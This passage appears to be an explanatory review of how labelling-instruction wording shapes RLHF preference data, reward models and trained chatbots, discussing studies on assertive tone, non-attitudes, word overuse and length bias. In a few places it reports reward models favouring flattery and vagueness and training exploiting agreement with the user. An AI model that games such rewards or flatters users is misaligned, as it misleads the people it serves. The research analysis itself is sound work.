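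The researchers did not randomly assign workers to the three questions, and the questions openly ask for different things. The results therefore can't show what would happen if, for example, a developer changed "better" to "preferable". They do suggest that when a developer asks for the better answer, workers apply a mixture of criteria in proportions they choose themselves.

### Confident answers and factual errors

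More specific questions should help, but workers may still let a general impression influence their answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared a general question with specific ones. One group of crowd workers on Prolific rated the overall quality of texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group said whether the same texts contained each of ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition, or refusing a reasonable request. The 900 texts, most of them written by language models, included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

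Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer had the largest effect. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's material also lowered scores, but much less. False statements take more effort to spot than refusals, so workers answering the general question probably give more weight to errors that are easy to notice.

The specific questions also had a weakness. As a check, the researchers included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory. Neither fault depends on the prompt, and workers had instructions to judge facts in absolute terms. The researchers suspect that a poor first impression affected workers' other judgments. They suggest that precise instructions, several examples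 and a trained group of workers could reduce this effect but not remove it.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether a confident tone has a similar influence. They used hidden instructions to make models answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. Crowd workers checked the answers for errors, and the researchers checked 300 of them more carefully for each type of error. The results exclude answers that workers marked as refusals, which the cautious instructions made much more common.

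Workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. Workers also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without any instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what the study was about, so their judgements are not a perfect standard, but they had taken more care over the facts.

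Assertiveness also had a 0.68 correlation with overall quality scores. This doesn't prove that tone raised the scores, because better answers may also sound more assertive. The error checks are stronger evidence that tone misleads people, because the question there was explicitly about facts. Telling workers to judge accuracy may therefore help less than giving them the time and sources to check it.

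Preference training could pass this bias on to models. Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command 52B, which also learned from preference scores but by a different method. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models also differed in size, developer and training data.

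## When a wording effect is a distortion and when it is an instruction

Anyone with enough time can check a factual claim, so Hosking and colleagues could tell that a confident tone had misled workers. No similar check can establish which of two accurate answers is better. If rewording the question lowers the share of workers who choose an answer from 82% to 70%, the change is an error only if one of those figures is closer to what the labels were supposed to record. People who study preference data disagree about what the labels should record.

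### A preference with error added

One view is that workers have a preference before anyone asks, and the wording adds error to it. Developers who use the Bradley-Terry formula usually assume something like this, treating each choice as a noisy report of a real difference between two scores. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that gives each worker j a "rationality" parameter, βⱼ. In its usual form it is:

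P(worker j prefers a to b) = logistic(βⱼ × [r(a) − r(b)])

A worker with a β of 0 chooses at random. If two answers' scores differ by 1.5, a worker with a β of 1 chooses the better answer 82% of the time, and one with a β of 0.2 does so about 57% of the time. An algorithm that estimates β can give less weight to unreliable workers' labels.

But as long as β is positive, it only moves choices towards or away from 50%. It can't represent a phrase that makes most people switch to the other answer. That takes another term, w, for the push that the wording gives towards answer a:

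P(a preferred to b) = logistic(r(a) − r(b) + w)

Shares of 82% and 70% under two wordings correspond to totals of about 1.5 and 0.85, so the two values of w differ by about 0.65. We can't tell how much of either total comes from preference and how much from wording, because there are three unknowns and only two measurements. Separating them requires a neutral wording, for which w is 0.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that rewording the question leaves people's values unchanged, which was reasonable in a game where participants had learned what everything was worth. They also suggest deliberately asking different questions and combining the labels. For example, labels based on outcomes would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and labels based on decisions would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

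### Preferences formed while answering

A second view holds that people normally construct their preferences when asked. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people do not have a complete ranking of options in their heads. Part of the evidence is that people sometimes choose one option but put a higher price on another. The political scientist John Zaller similarly proposed that people hold mixed considerations about a political topic and answer based on the ones that come to mind.

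On this view, no wording is neutral, because every question brings some considerations to mind and leaves out others, so the term w has no natural zero. The idea is familiar in the field. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists dependence on context and framing among the problems with preference data, along with drift during and after labelling.

A constructed preference can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses the same answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible, but they object to treating it like a settled opinion.

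### The guideline as the target

A social media company that trains a model to enforce its hate speech policy needs labels that follow the policy, whatever its workers think of a post. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this prescriptive annotation, in which the guidelines set out one belief and workers apply it. In descriptive annotation, workers give their own views, and the labels serve as a detailed survey. They favor neither approach but ask task designers to choose one, because a task that leaves the choice open produces data that neither represents the workers' views nor applies a single standard.

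To illustrate the difference, the researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa, like Cohen's, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
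| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Agreement of 74% gives a kappa of only 0.20 because one label was so much more common that people would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance. Asking about "criteria" and adding a short definition did not bring people closer to a shared standard. By these figures, the rarer label made up about a fifth of the answers under both questions, so the rewording probably didn't change how often people called a post hateful either. Only the detailed guidelines had a large effect, and the researchers intended it.

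High agreement among workers doesn't show that the guidelines are right. Röttger and colleagues warn that basing guidelines on one belief can mean ignoring minority views, and that no guidelines cover every case. But they also point out that people can read and challenge a written standard.

*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) argues that collecting preferences for RLHF is both survey research and content moderation. Developers select people, question them and combine their answers, as in a survey. The work also resembles moderation because the results determine what a model may produce, and developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour. The paper argues that current projects are weak as surveys in what they measure, whom the raters represent and how they combine answers, and that they embed moderation rules so deeply in the model that outsiders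 can hardly examine them.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that workers can have and shows how the wording of a question can suggest one or another. In the table, evidence has two rows because workers can provide evidence about facts or about other people's views.

| Role | Example of a question | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extension: apply the designers' judgement to new cases | "Which best fits company policy?" | People likely to judge as the designers would |
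| Evidence about a fact | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | People with relevant knowledge |
| Evidence about a community's views | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion |
| Authority: help decide what the system may do | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | A random or representative sample |

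The workers' role also determines how to check their labels. If workers are meant to extend the designers' judgement, the designers can check the labels against their own answers. If workers are meant to be a representative sample, this check would defeat the purpose, and disagreement among them may be what the developer needs to know. InstructGPT's final evaluations mostly used contractors to extend OpenAI's judgement, since OpenAI told them which qualities to put first. Many questions, such as whether an output is offensive, fit any of the roles. Workers then have to guess which role is intended, and two who guess differently will disagree even if they hold the same views.

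Coyne recommends choosing a role for each aspect of the task separately. A developer could ask experts whether a medical answer is accurate, a representative sample whether it is offensive, and trained workers whether it follows the house style.

### The argument that many labels are not preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues use survey research and two existing datasets to argue that many RLHF labels do not record genuine preferences. Their argument has five premises:

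1. Training on preference labels assumes that people have preferences about the outputs, that the task captures them, and that combining many answers recovers them.
2. People often answer without having an opinion, form one while answering, or understand the same question differently.
3. This is most likely when a question is abstract, unfamiliar or about values, as many questions about harm and political neutrality are.
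4. People with a genuine preference should give consistent answers to equivalent versions of a question.
5. In two datasets of human ratings, people often gave inconsistent answers.

They conclude that developers should test whether labels record preferences before, or at least while, working out how to combine them.

The best-known evidence that people answer questions without having an opinion comes from political surveys. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that people's answers on several issues correlated poorly with their earlier answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two concrete outputs may be easier than answering an abstract political question, and that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better.

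The premise about consistency is the most open to dispute. The researchers call consistency necessary but not sufficient for a valid label. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency test while answering a different question from the one the developer meant. But the researchers also recognize that people can have genuine preferences they haven't fully settled. These people may answer inconsistently, so failing a test doesn't prove that someone has no preference.

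### Four kinds of response

The paper sorts responses into four types. The table gives an example of each from PRISM, where one person scored the same reply more than once.

| Type | Reply being scored | Scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | An ordinary reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
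| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 91, 50 | Fix the task or screen the workers |
| Genuine preference, here an unsettled one | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests to help tell these types apart. Developers can repeat an item later, reword it, swap the order of two answers, or check whether someone takes a similar position on related items. For the first three, they can calculate a score for each worker:

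consistency = equivalent pairs answered alike / all equivalent pairs shown

The paper suggests counting answers as alike if they fall within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale. A low consistency score on repeated items points to non-attitudes, while a low score on reworded items points to constructed preferences. Sensitivity to order suggests the worker is taking shortcuts.

From PRISM, the researchers took 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had scored very similar material twice. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs, or 20%. But in just over half of these, the replies were not identical, so a different score may have been fair. The researchers therefore looked more closely at 44 pairs in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as an unsettled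 genuine preference.

These classifications depend on the researchers' judgement of what someone could plausibly care about. The researchers put all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges under non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to prefer one such reply to another. They present the close match between content and classification as support for the four types, but they had considered the content when they classified each case. The scores for "Hello" could also have other explanations. For example, participants may have scored the reply by comparing it with better or worse ones shown beside it.

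The researchers admit that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same, and that others might classify borderline cases differently. They also examined only inconsistent ratings, so the 25 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

### Similar requests, different harm ratings

In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of seven pairs of similar prompts. By the 15-point rule, 240 of 673 comparisons (36%) were inconsistent.

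This figure overstates inconsistency, because the researchers considered only three of the seven pairs equivalent. In another pair, they expected people to rate a request for information about self-injury as less harmful if it mentioned wanting to avoid the risks. In the appendix, they count a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction as consistent. By the appendix's figures, about 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies were such gaps.

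The three equivalent pairs provide a better test.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2, 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2, 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6, 64.7 | 24.2% |

Many people changed their rating of the app request considerably, but they moved in both directions and the average hardly changed. The average ratings of the reactor prompts differed by 15 points, so the wording apparently shifted many people's ratings in the same direction. Adding workers would not correct that. Since nobody rated an identical prompt twice, we can't tell how much individual ratings would have varied without rewording.

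The reactor prompts may not be fully equivalent either. One was a request for ways to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other for ways to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone could read the first as an attempt to cause an accident and the second as reckless greed. Ghafouri and colleagues report that one researcher judged which pairs were equivalent, and that independent checks would make the results more reliable.

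### Does filtering remove error or people?

The paper's best-known results use a different definition of inconsistency. Language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme, the researchers then calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

A low ratio means a person's ratings vary less within a theme than across a random set of prompts. But prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. Suppose five prompts about animals range from mild teasing to graphic cruelty. One person rates them 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100, with a variance of 14. Another rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, with a variance of 800. If each person's ratings of a random set have a variance of 1,000, the ratios are 0.014 and 0.8. The second person counts as much less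 consistent, although both put the prompts in a sensible order.

The half of the raters with lower ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. This figure is the gap between the two halves, although the abstract describes it as a shift caused by filtering out inconsistent raters. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by half as much, about 6.6 points.

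The abstract also states that filtering changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The appendix doesn't show how these counts lead to 18.6%. If the percentage combines both counts, there were about 150 prompts, and removing the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts. The paper gives no figure for removing a random half of the raters, which would also change some close verdicts.

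Ghafouri and colleagues take the lower harm ratings from inconsistent people as evidence that inconsistency is not random noise. But carelessness could also lower the ratings. For example, if someone would rate harmful prompts 90 on average but clicks at random a third of the time, and random clicks average about 50, their average falls to about 77 even though their opinions are no more permissive. Filtering out inconsistent people would remove error if they were careless, but it would remove real opinions if they distinguish more finely between prompts or consider fewer of them harmful.

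In response to the charge of inattention, the researchers say that the inconsistencies depend on content and framing, and persist among people who pass attention checks. They also found that age, gender, politics and other traits predicted the ratio poorly. Filtering is therefore unlikely to exclude a recognizable demographic group, but could still exclude a point of view. Asking the permissive raters about the same prompts two weeks later would help, because people with a settled view should give similar low ratings again.

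Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering makes reward models better. They acknowledge that one could instead keep everyone and add parameters for each worker and item to the formula. They accept that such models can fit the inconsistencies, but argue that the types need different remedies, since no parameter can recover an opinion someone never had.

### A survey with 15 participants

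The researchers also surveyed 15 people, who rated two pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, along with 15 PRISM-style items. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between the two versions of a prompt. The shift was statistically significant for one pair (p = 0.025) but not the other. Yet the researchers also report that only about 13% of participants changed any rating of equivalent material by 15 points or more.

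These figures are very hard to reconcile. Thirteen percent of 15 people is two people. An average shift of 17.7 points is barely possible if those two moved by about 50 points and nearly everyone else moved by almost 15 in the same direction. But the paper gives a standard deviation of 11.5, which for two pairs implies average shifts of about 10 and 26 points. An average of 26 would require both people to move across the whole scale and the other 13 to each move by almost exactly 15. One of the figures is probably wrong, or measures something other than what the text describes.

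Even with consistent figures, the survey would provide little evidence about the wording of instructions, because the researchers changed the request people were rating in the prompt pairs and kept the question about harm the same. One PRISM-style example changes the question from "How much do you like this answer?" to "How much do you prefer this response?", but the paper gives no separate result for it.

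### What consistency tests would cost

For ordinary projects, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each worker's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a project that costs $5,000. They also recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per worker. That is easy when someone rates 2,000 items, but a crowd worker who labels 50 would have to see at least 30% of them twice.

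For more important datasets, the paper suggests rewording 10–15% of items. Someone must first decide which wordings are equivalent. The paper treats "harmfulness" and "dangerous" as equivalent, but rejects adding "and complete" to a question about accuracy. A developer with a detailed policy might well consider a prompt that asks for insults harmful but not dangerous. Before using the test to judge workers, the developer would have to check that the guidelines treat the two words alike.

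### Raters told to prefer short answers

Suppose workers compare two correct explanations of how to descale a kettle, one two sentences long and the other two pages long. 60% choose the long one when asked which is better. The developer then adds an instruction to prefer the shorter answer when both are correct, and the share choosing the long one falls to 15%.

The instruction may have hidden a preference workers already had, or it may have corrected an error if they had been mistaking length for quality. The developer can't tell which from the labels, but could give each answer to people who need to descale a kettle and see which they find more useful.

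If workers form their preference while answering, neither 60% nor 15% is the true figure. The developer can still publish the question with the labels and rely most on pairs where the same answer wins under several reasonable wordings.

If the guideline defines the target, the fall to 15% is what the developer wanted, and most of the remaining choices of the long answer are mistakes. The guideline in *Safe RLHF-V* is almost the opposite, penalizing replies without depth or detail, so the same worker could favour different answers under the two guidelines without changing their opinion.

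An intended instruction can have unintended effects. Workers told to favour short answers may also penalise an answer less for leaving out a safety warning. The developer can test for this by including pairs of equal length, where an instruction about length should make no difference. If the instruction changes the labels on those pairs, that part of its effect is a distortion by the developer's own standard.

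The same fall from 60% to 15% would be a distortion if the developer had caused it by accident, for example by asking which answer "gets to the point" when the aim was to find the most useful one. It can also mislead later if someone reuses the labels without the instruction and concludes that people dislike detail. To address this problem, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes storing the relevant guidelines with each label, noting that annotators usually keep no record of which guideline they applied to an item.

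## Whether wording effects reach the trained model

If a developer accidentally asks workers which answer "gets to the point", users will notice the effect on the labels only if training carries it into the finished model. Training averages out some errors and preserves others.

### What a reward model does with three kinds of error

In a simple reward model, an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. Liu and colleagues show that fitting such a model to preference labels is a logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two answers being compared. Logistic regression is a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

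The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose workers give correctness a weight of 1 and polish a weight of 0.2. Answer A leads by 1 in correctness and answer B leads by 1.5 in polish, so A's overall lead is 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7. The table shows how three errors would change the labels and the lead that a reward model learns from them.

| Error | Share choosing A | Lead learned for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.668 | 0.70 |
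| One worker in five clicks at random | 0.635 | 0.55 |
| The answer shown first gets a bonus of 0.5, in random order | 0.659 | 0.66 |
| The wording raises the weight of polish to 1.0 | 0.378 | −0.50 |

Random clicks move the share of labels that favour A towards one half. Collecting more labels doesn't correct this, but it makes it clearer that most workers prefer A, so the model can still learn the right order.

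The bonus for the first answer raises A's lead to 1.2 among workers who see A first and lowers it to 0.2 among those who see B first. The shares choosing A are 0.769 and 0.550, which average 0.659. A reward model that scores each answer separately doesn't receive its position as input, so with random order it can't learn a preference for the first answer. But if A always came second, the model would learn a lead of only 0.2 and would underrate whatever distinguishes A from B.

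The reward model can learn a preference for polish because polish is a property of the answers. It then applies the higher weight to every answer it scores. For two equally correct answers with the same 1.5 gap in polish, it would predict that 82% of workers prefer the more polished one, up from 57%. Collecting more labels would make the result look more certain without removing this effect. The margin of error around A's 38% is about 10 percentage points with 100 independent labels and about 1 point with 10,000.

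### How demonstrations pass on a phrase

A model that learns from demonstrations tries to match the frequencies in them. Suppose 60% of the product descriptions that workers write begin with "Introducing", because the worked example did. If the model gives that opening a probability of p, its average training penalty for the choice of opening is:

penalty = −[0.6 × ln(p) + 0.4 × ln(1 − p)]

This is smallest when p is 0.6. A chatbot that picks words at random according to their probabilities would then begin about 60% of its product descriptions with "Introducing", while one that always picks the most probable word would begin all of them that way.

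More varied data would make the model use the phrase less often. If this group wrote only a quarter of the demonstrations and the phrase opened 4% of the others, it would open 18% of the full set. But if the groups answered recognizably different kinds of prompts, the model could still learn to use the phrase at the original rate on prompts like this group's.

A few thousand demonstrations can matter more than their share of the total training text suggests, because fine-tuning comes after pretraining and directly trains the kind of answer that users will see. A small set may still not replace the habits a model learned from its much larger pretraining data.

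In the datasets that Parmar and colleagues studied, workers wrote questions for models to read, and models trained on a narrow range of questions did worse on other kinds. When workers write demonstrations, the model learns to produce text like theirs, so phrases they copied from the instructions could appear in the output that users see.

### "Delve", "underscore" and "nuanced"

Words such as "delve" became much more common in scientific abstracts after people began writing with chatbots. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused. They found these words much less often in research abstracts, news text and Wikipedia, which makes pretraining data an unlikely source of the overuse. Juzek and Ward also found no evidence that the words are especially common in Nigerian English or another variety that raters might speak.

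The researchers then asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts, one with several of these words and one without. The 607 relevant ratings showed no significant preference (p = 0.174). Participants tended to dislike abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with chatbots. The researchers had also made ChatGPT use certain words whether or not they suited the abstract, which may have made those versions worse.

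In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 abstracts. One had only been pretrained, and the other had also had fine-tuning and preference training. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the pretrained-only version's text and 124.9 times in the other's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, but the lower figure is based on only one or two occurrences.

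The two versions differ in several training stages, so this comparison can't show whether demonstrations or preference labels were responsible. Juzek and Ward think preference labels are the more likely cause because they know of no evidence that instruction tuning leads to overused words. But if demonstration writers copied a phrase from their instructions, the model could learn to overuse it.

To test the preference explanation, the researchers had Llama write many abstracts from the same keywords. For each of 30 topics, they chose two abstracts of similar length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They recruited 400 Prolific participants, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, and asked which abstract they "overall prefer". In the 4,039 ratings that remained after exclusions, participants chose the abstract with more overused words 52.4% of the time.

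This result is less certain than the paper suggests. The main test (p < 0.01) treats every rating as independent, although each person gave up to 20. A second analysis accounts for differences between participants and between topics, but its p-value tests whether the share differs from 0% rather than from 50%, the relevant comparison. Its standard error works out to about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. If the true share were 50%, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

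Participants also chose versions with "nuanced" only 46.6% of the time, although this word increased the most in Llama's text. The researchers noticed this pattern afterwards and had not planned to test it.

Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may treat impressive words as a sign of quality. But they excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks or answering too fast, and these may have been the people most likely to use that shortcut. All participants answered the same question, so the experiment doesn't show whether its wording matters. The researchers list features of the task as one possible explanation, along with raters' age, location and dialect. They could test the effect of wording by asking one group which abstract is clearer and another which sounds more scientific.

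Even a slight preference could have a large effect on a model. With the best possible balance between the score and RLHF's penalty for drifting from the earlier model, an answer's new probability is proportional to:

old probability × e^(score/τ)

where τ is the strength of the penalty. If 52.4% of raters prefer the version with the overused words, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a lead of about 0.096. With an illustrative τ of 0.1, training would multiply its odds against the other version by 2.6. A model that wrote such versions 10% of the time would then write them more than 22% of the time, provided that the preference is real and training works perfectly.

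### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a training reward. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

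The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same task. As mentions increased in training samples with the Nerdy instructions, they also increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI also found many examples with these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, so the habit may also have spread through demonstrations.

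The case shows that rewarding one style can teach a model an unrelated habit. It doesn't show that instructions to workers can do the same, because OpenAI didn't compare two wordings and doesn't say whether people or a model gave the scores, or what criteria they used.

Fine-tuning and preference training don't always produce such habits. *Not X, but When* (2026) describes a sentence pattern that chatbots overuse in Mandarin. Commercial models used it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human writing. The researchers gave the same 1,061 prompts to 12 versions of smaller open models, seven of which had undergone fine-tuning or preference training. Ten of the 12 used the pattern less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, and none used it more than 1.41 times. The open and commercial models differ in size, data and training, and the researchers compared finished models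 without varying anyone's instructions.

### Lists, jargon and length in reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced the stylistic preferences of four reward models to the models' training labels. They examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork training data. When only one answer in a pair contained a list or similar structure, the labels favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%.

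The researchers call these labels human, but the collection combines several datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a later series of reward models, notes that language models have labelled much of the preference data in circulation. Some of the 65.5% may therefore reflect a language model's preferences.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add one feature at a time: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They compared which version the reward models chose, the original or the rewrite, with which version people chose. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The models had apparently learned to favour features that people slightly disliked when little else differed. In the training data, these features may have accompanied real merits that the reward models couldn't separate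 from style.

In the human comparison, the instructions for most of the features told crowd workers to "pay close attention to the content and formatting" and justify their choices in detail. The preference for lists was stronger in this test than in the training labels. The researchers suggest that lists stood out more because little else differed between the answers, but the instruction to look at formatting may also have contributed, and nobody tested the same pairs without it.

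The best evidence that labels shape reward models comes from the study's retraining experiment. The researchers added training pairs in which an answer with an unwanted feature always lost. Average disagreement between reward models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on a general test of reward models stayed almost the same. Disagreement fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Because the researchers changed the labels directly, the experiment shows that reward models respond to changes in labels, but not that a new instruction would change the labels enough to affect the model.

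*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarizes earlier research which found that annotators in several projects tended to choose longer answers. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, people also favoured the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate, but they favoured the shorter one when the difference was very large.

A preference for longer responses can be reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that thorough explanations tend to be longer and that users sometimes ask for detail. Guidelines that reward depth could therefore make a reward model favour length even if every worker applies them correctly.

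Developers can try to remove a preference for length after collecting the labels, but they may overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model favoured wordy answers to school maths questions, while newer ones could penalize them. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one preference can lead training to exploit another, such as agreement with the user. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) considers paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length. These papers analyze existing labels or reward models, so they can't show how much of each preference came from the labelling instructions.

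Differences between public reward models can't show whether wording effects reach the trained model either. Christian and colleagues found that ten models with similar purposes ranked one-word answers very differently. The models also gave low scores to the names of some social groups, perhaps because harmlessness training led them to associate those names with harmful text. Instructions about harm could have contributed, but the models also differed in their data and training methods.

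### The missing experiment

A direct test would randomly assign workers to one of two wordings of the same task and have everyone judge the same pairs of answers. Researchers would train a reward model on each set of labels, then use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model. They would compare the length, style and accuracy of the two models' answers, and ask people who had seen neither wording which answers they preferred.

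They would also need at least two groups of workers with identical instructions, and several training runs per group, to distinguish the effect of the wording from ordinary differences between workers or runs. Detecting a change in one answer's share from 60% to 65% would take roughly 1,500 independent labels per wording, and more if each worker gave many labels. Even a small research group may be able to afford the labels, but training many language models would cost more.

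No published experiment seems to do all this with people judging chatbot answers. Kern and colleagues trained BERT models on labels from different task layouts, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learned rewards from differently worded questions about a driving game. Two studies from 2025 come closer to doing this for chatbots.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the same annotators labelled three sets of answer pairs under different conditions. For the first set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For the second, they also saw guidelines and a description of the task, including the qualities a good answer should have. For the third, they could also use search engines and advanced language models. A reward model trained on the starting data averaged 71.0 across several tests. With labels from the first set added, the average rose to 71.4; with the second, it rose to 72.1; and with the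 third, to 74.2.

The benefit of the full procedure looks substantial, but it included fact-checking tools as well as instructions. The guidelines and task descriptions improved the score by only 0.7 points over labels made without them. Reward models trained on the three sets of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before the new labelling, so the pairs themselves could account for much of this gain. The researchers report reward model scores for these three conditions, but no results for language models trained with those reward models.

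*AIR* measures how labelling instructions affect a language model trained on the labels, but its labeller is a model rather than a crowd worker. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct six versions of a scoring task. They used direct preference optimization to train a copy of the same smaller model on each set of labels, and tested each copy on five benchmarks.

| Instructions to the labelling model | Average score after training |
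|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.03 |
| Score one answer at a time | 43.45 |
| Score two answers together | 41.47 |
| Two answers, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Two answers, with an explanation | 41.75 |
| Two answers, with general guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 |
| Two answers, with detailed guidelines and an explanation | 40.33 |

Preference training improved the score by at least 6 points with every version. The five versions that showed two answers together differed by at most 1.4 points, and the table gives no margins of error, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers conclude that detailed guidelines harm performance because a checklist narrows the judge's view. But a language model may respond to guidelines differently than a person does. Average benchmark scores could also fail to reflect a change in tone or length that users would notice.

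### Reasons to expect small or large effects

A large mixed dataset can dilute the effect of one project's wording. If only a tenth of the labels in the earlier example came from the wording that favours polish, the share choosing A would fall from 66.8% to 63.9%, and the reward model would still score A higher. Trained raters who have discussed many examples may also depend less on the exact wording of a question.

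Models now produce many of the labels, so crowd workers have less direct influence. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained on 26 million preference pairs, only a modest share of which people checked. But people's judgements also affected the unchecked labels. The researchers gave the labelling models similar human-checked pairs as examples. For much of the remaining data, they kept a pair only if its label agreed with a reward model trained on the human-checked pairs. If the instructions had made the human checkers favour polished responses, that preference could have spread to millions of labels.

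Wording effects are also not diluted when everyone works from the same guideline. If all the labels come from the wording that favours polish, the share of labels choosing A falls to 38% and the reward model scores B higher. Using a single prompt for a labelling model creates the same risk, because one phrase can influence every label.

Choosing better raters may increase the effect of wording. Careful workers will consistently follow instructions that careless workers may not even read, and they will also act on implications the developer didn't intend.
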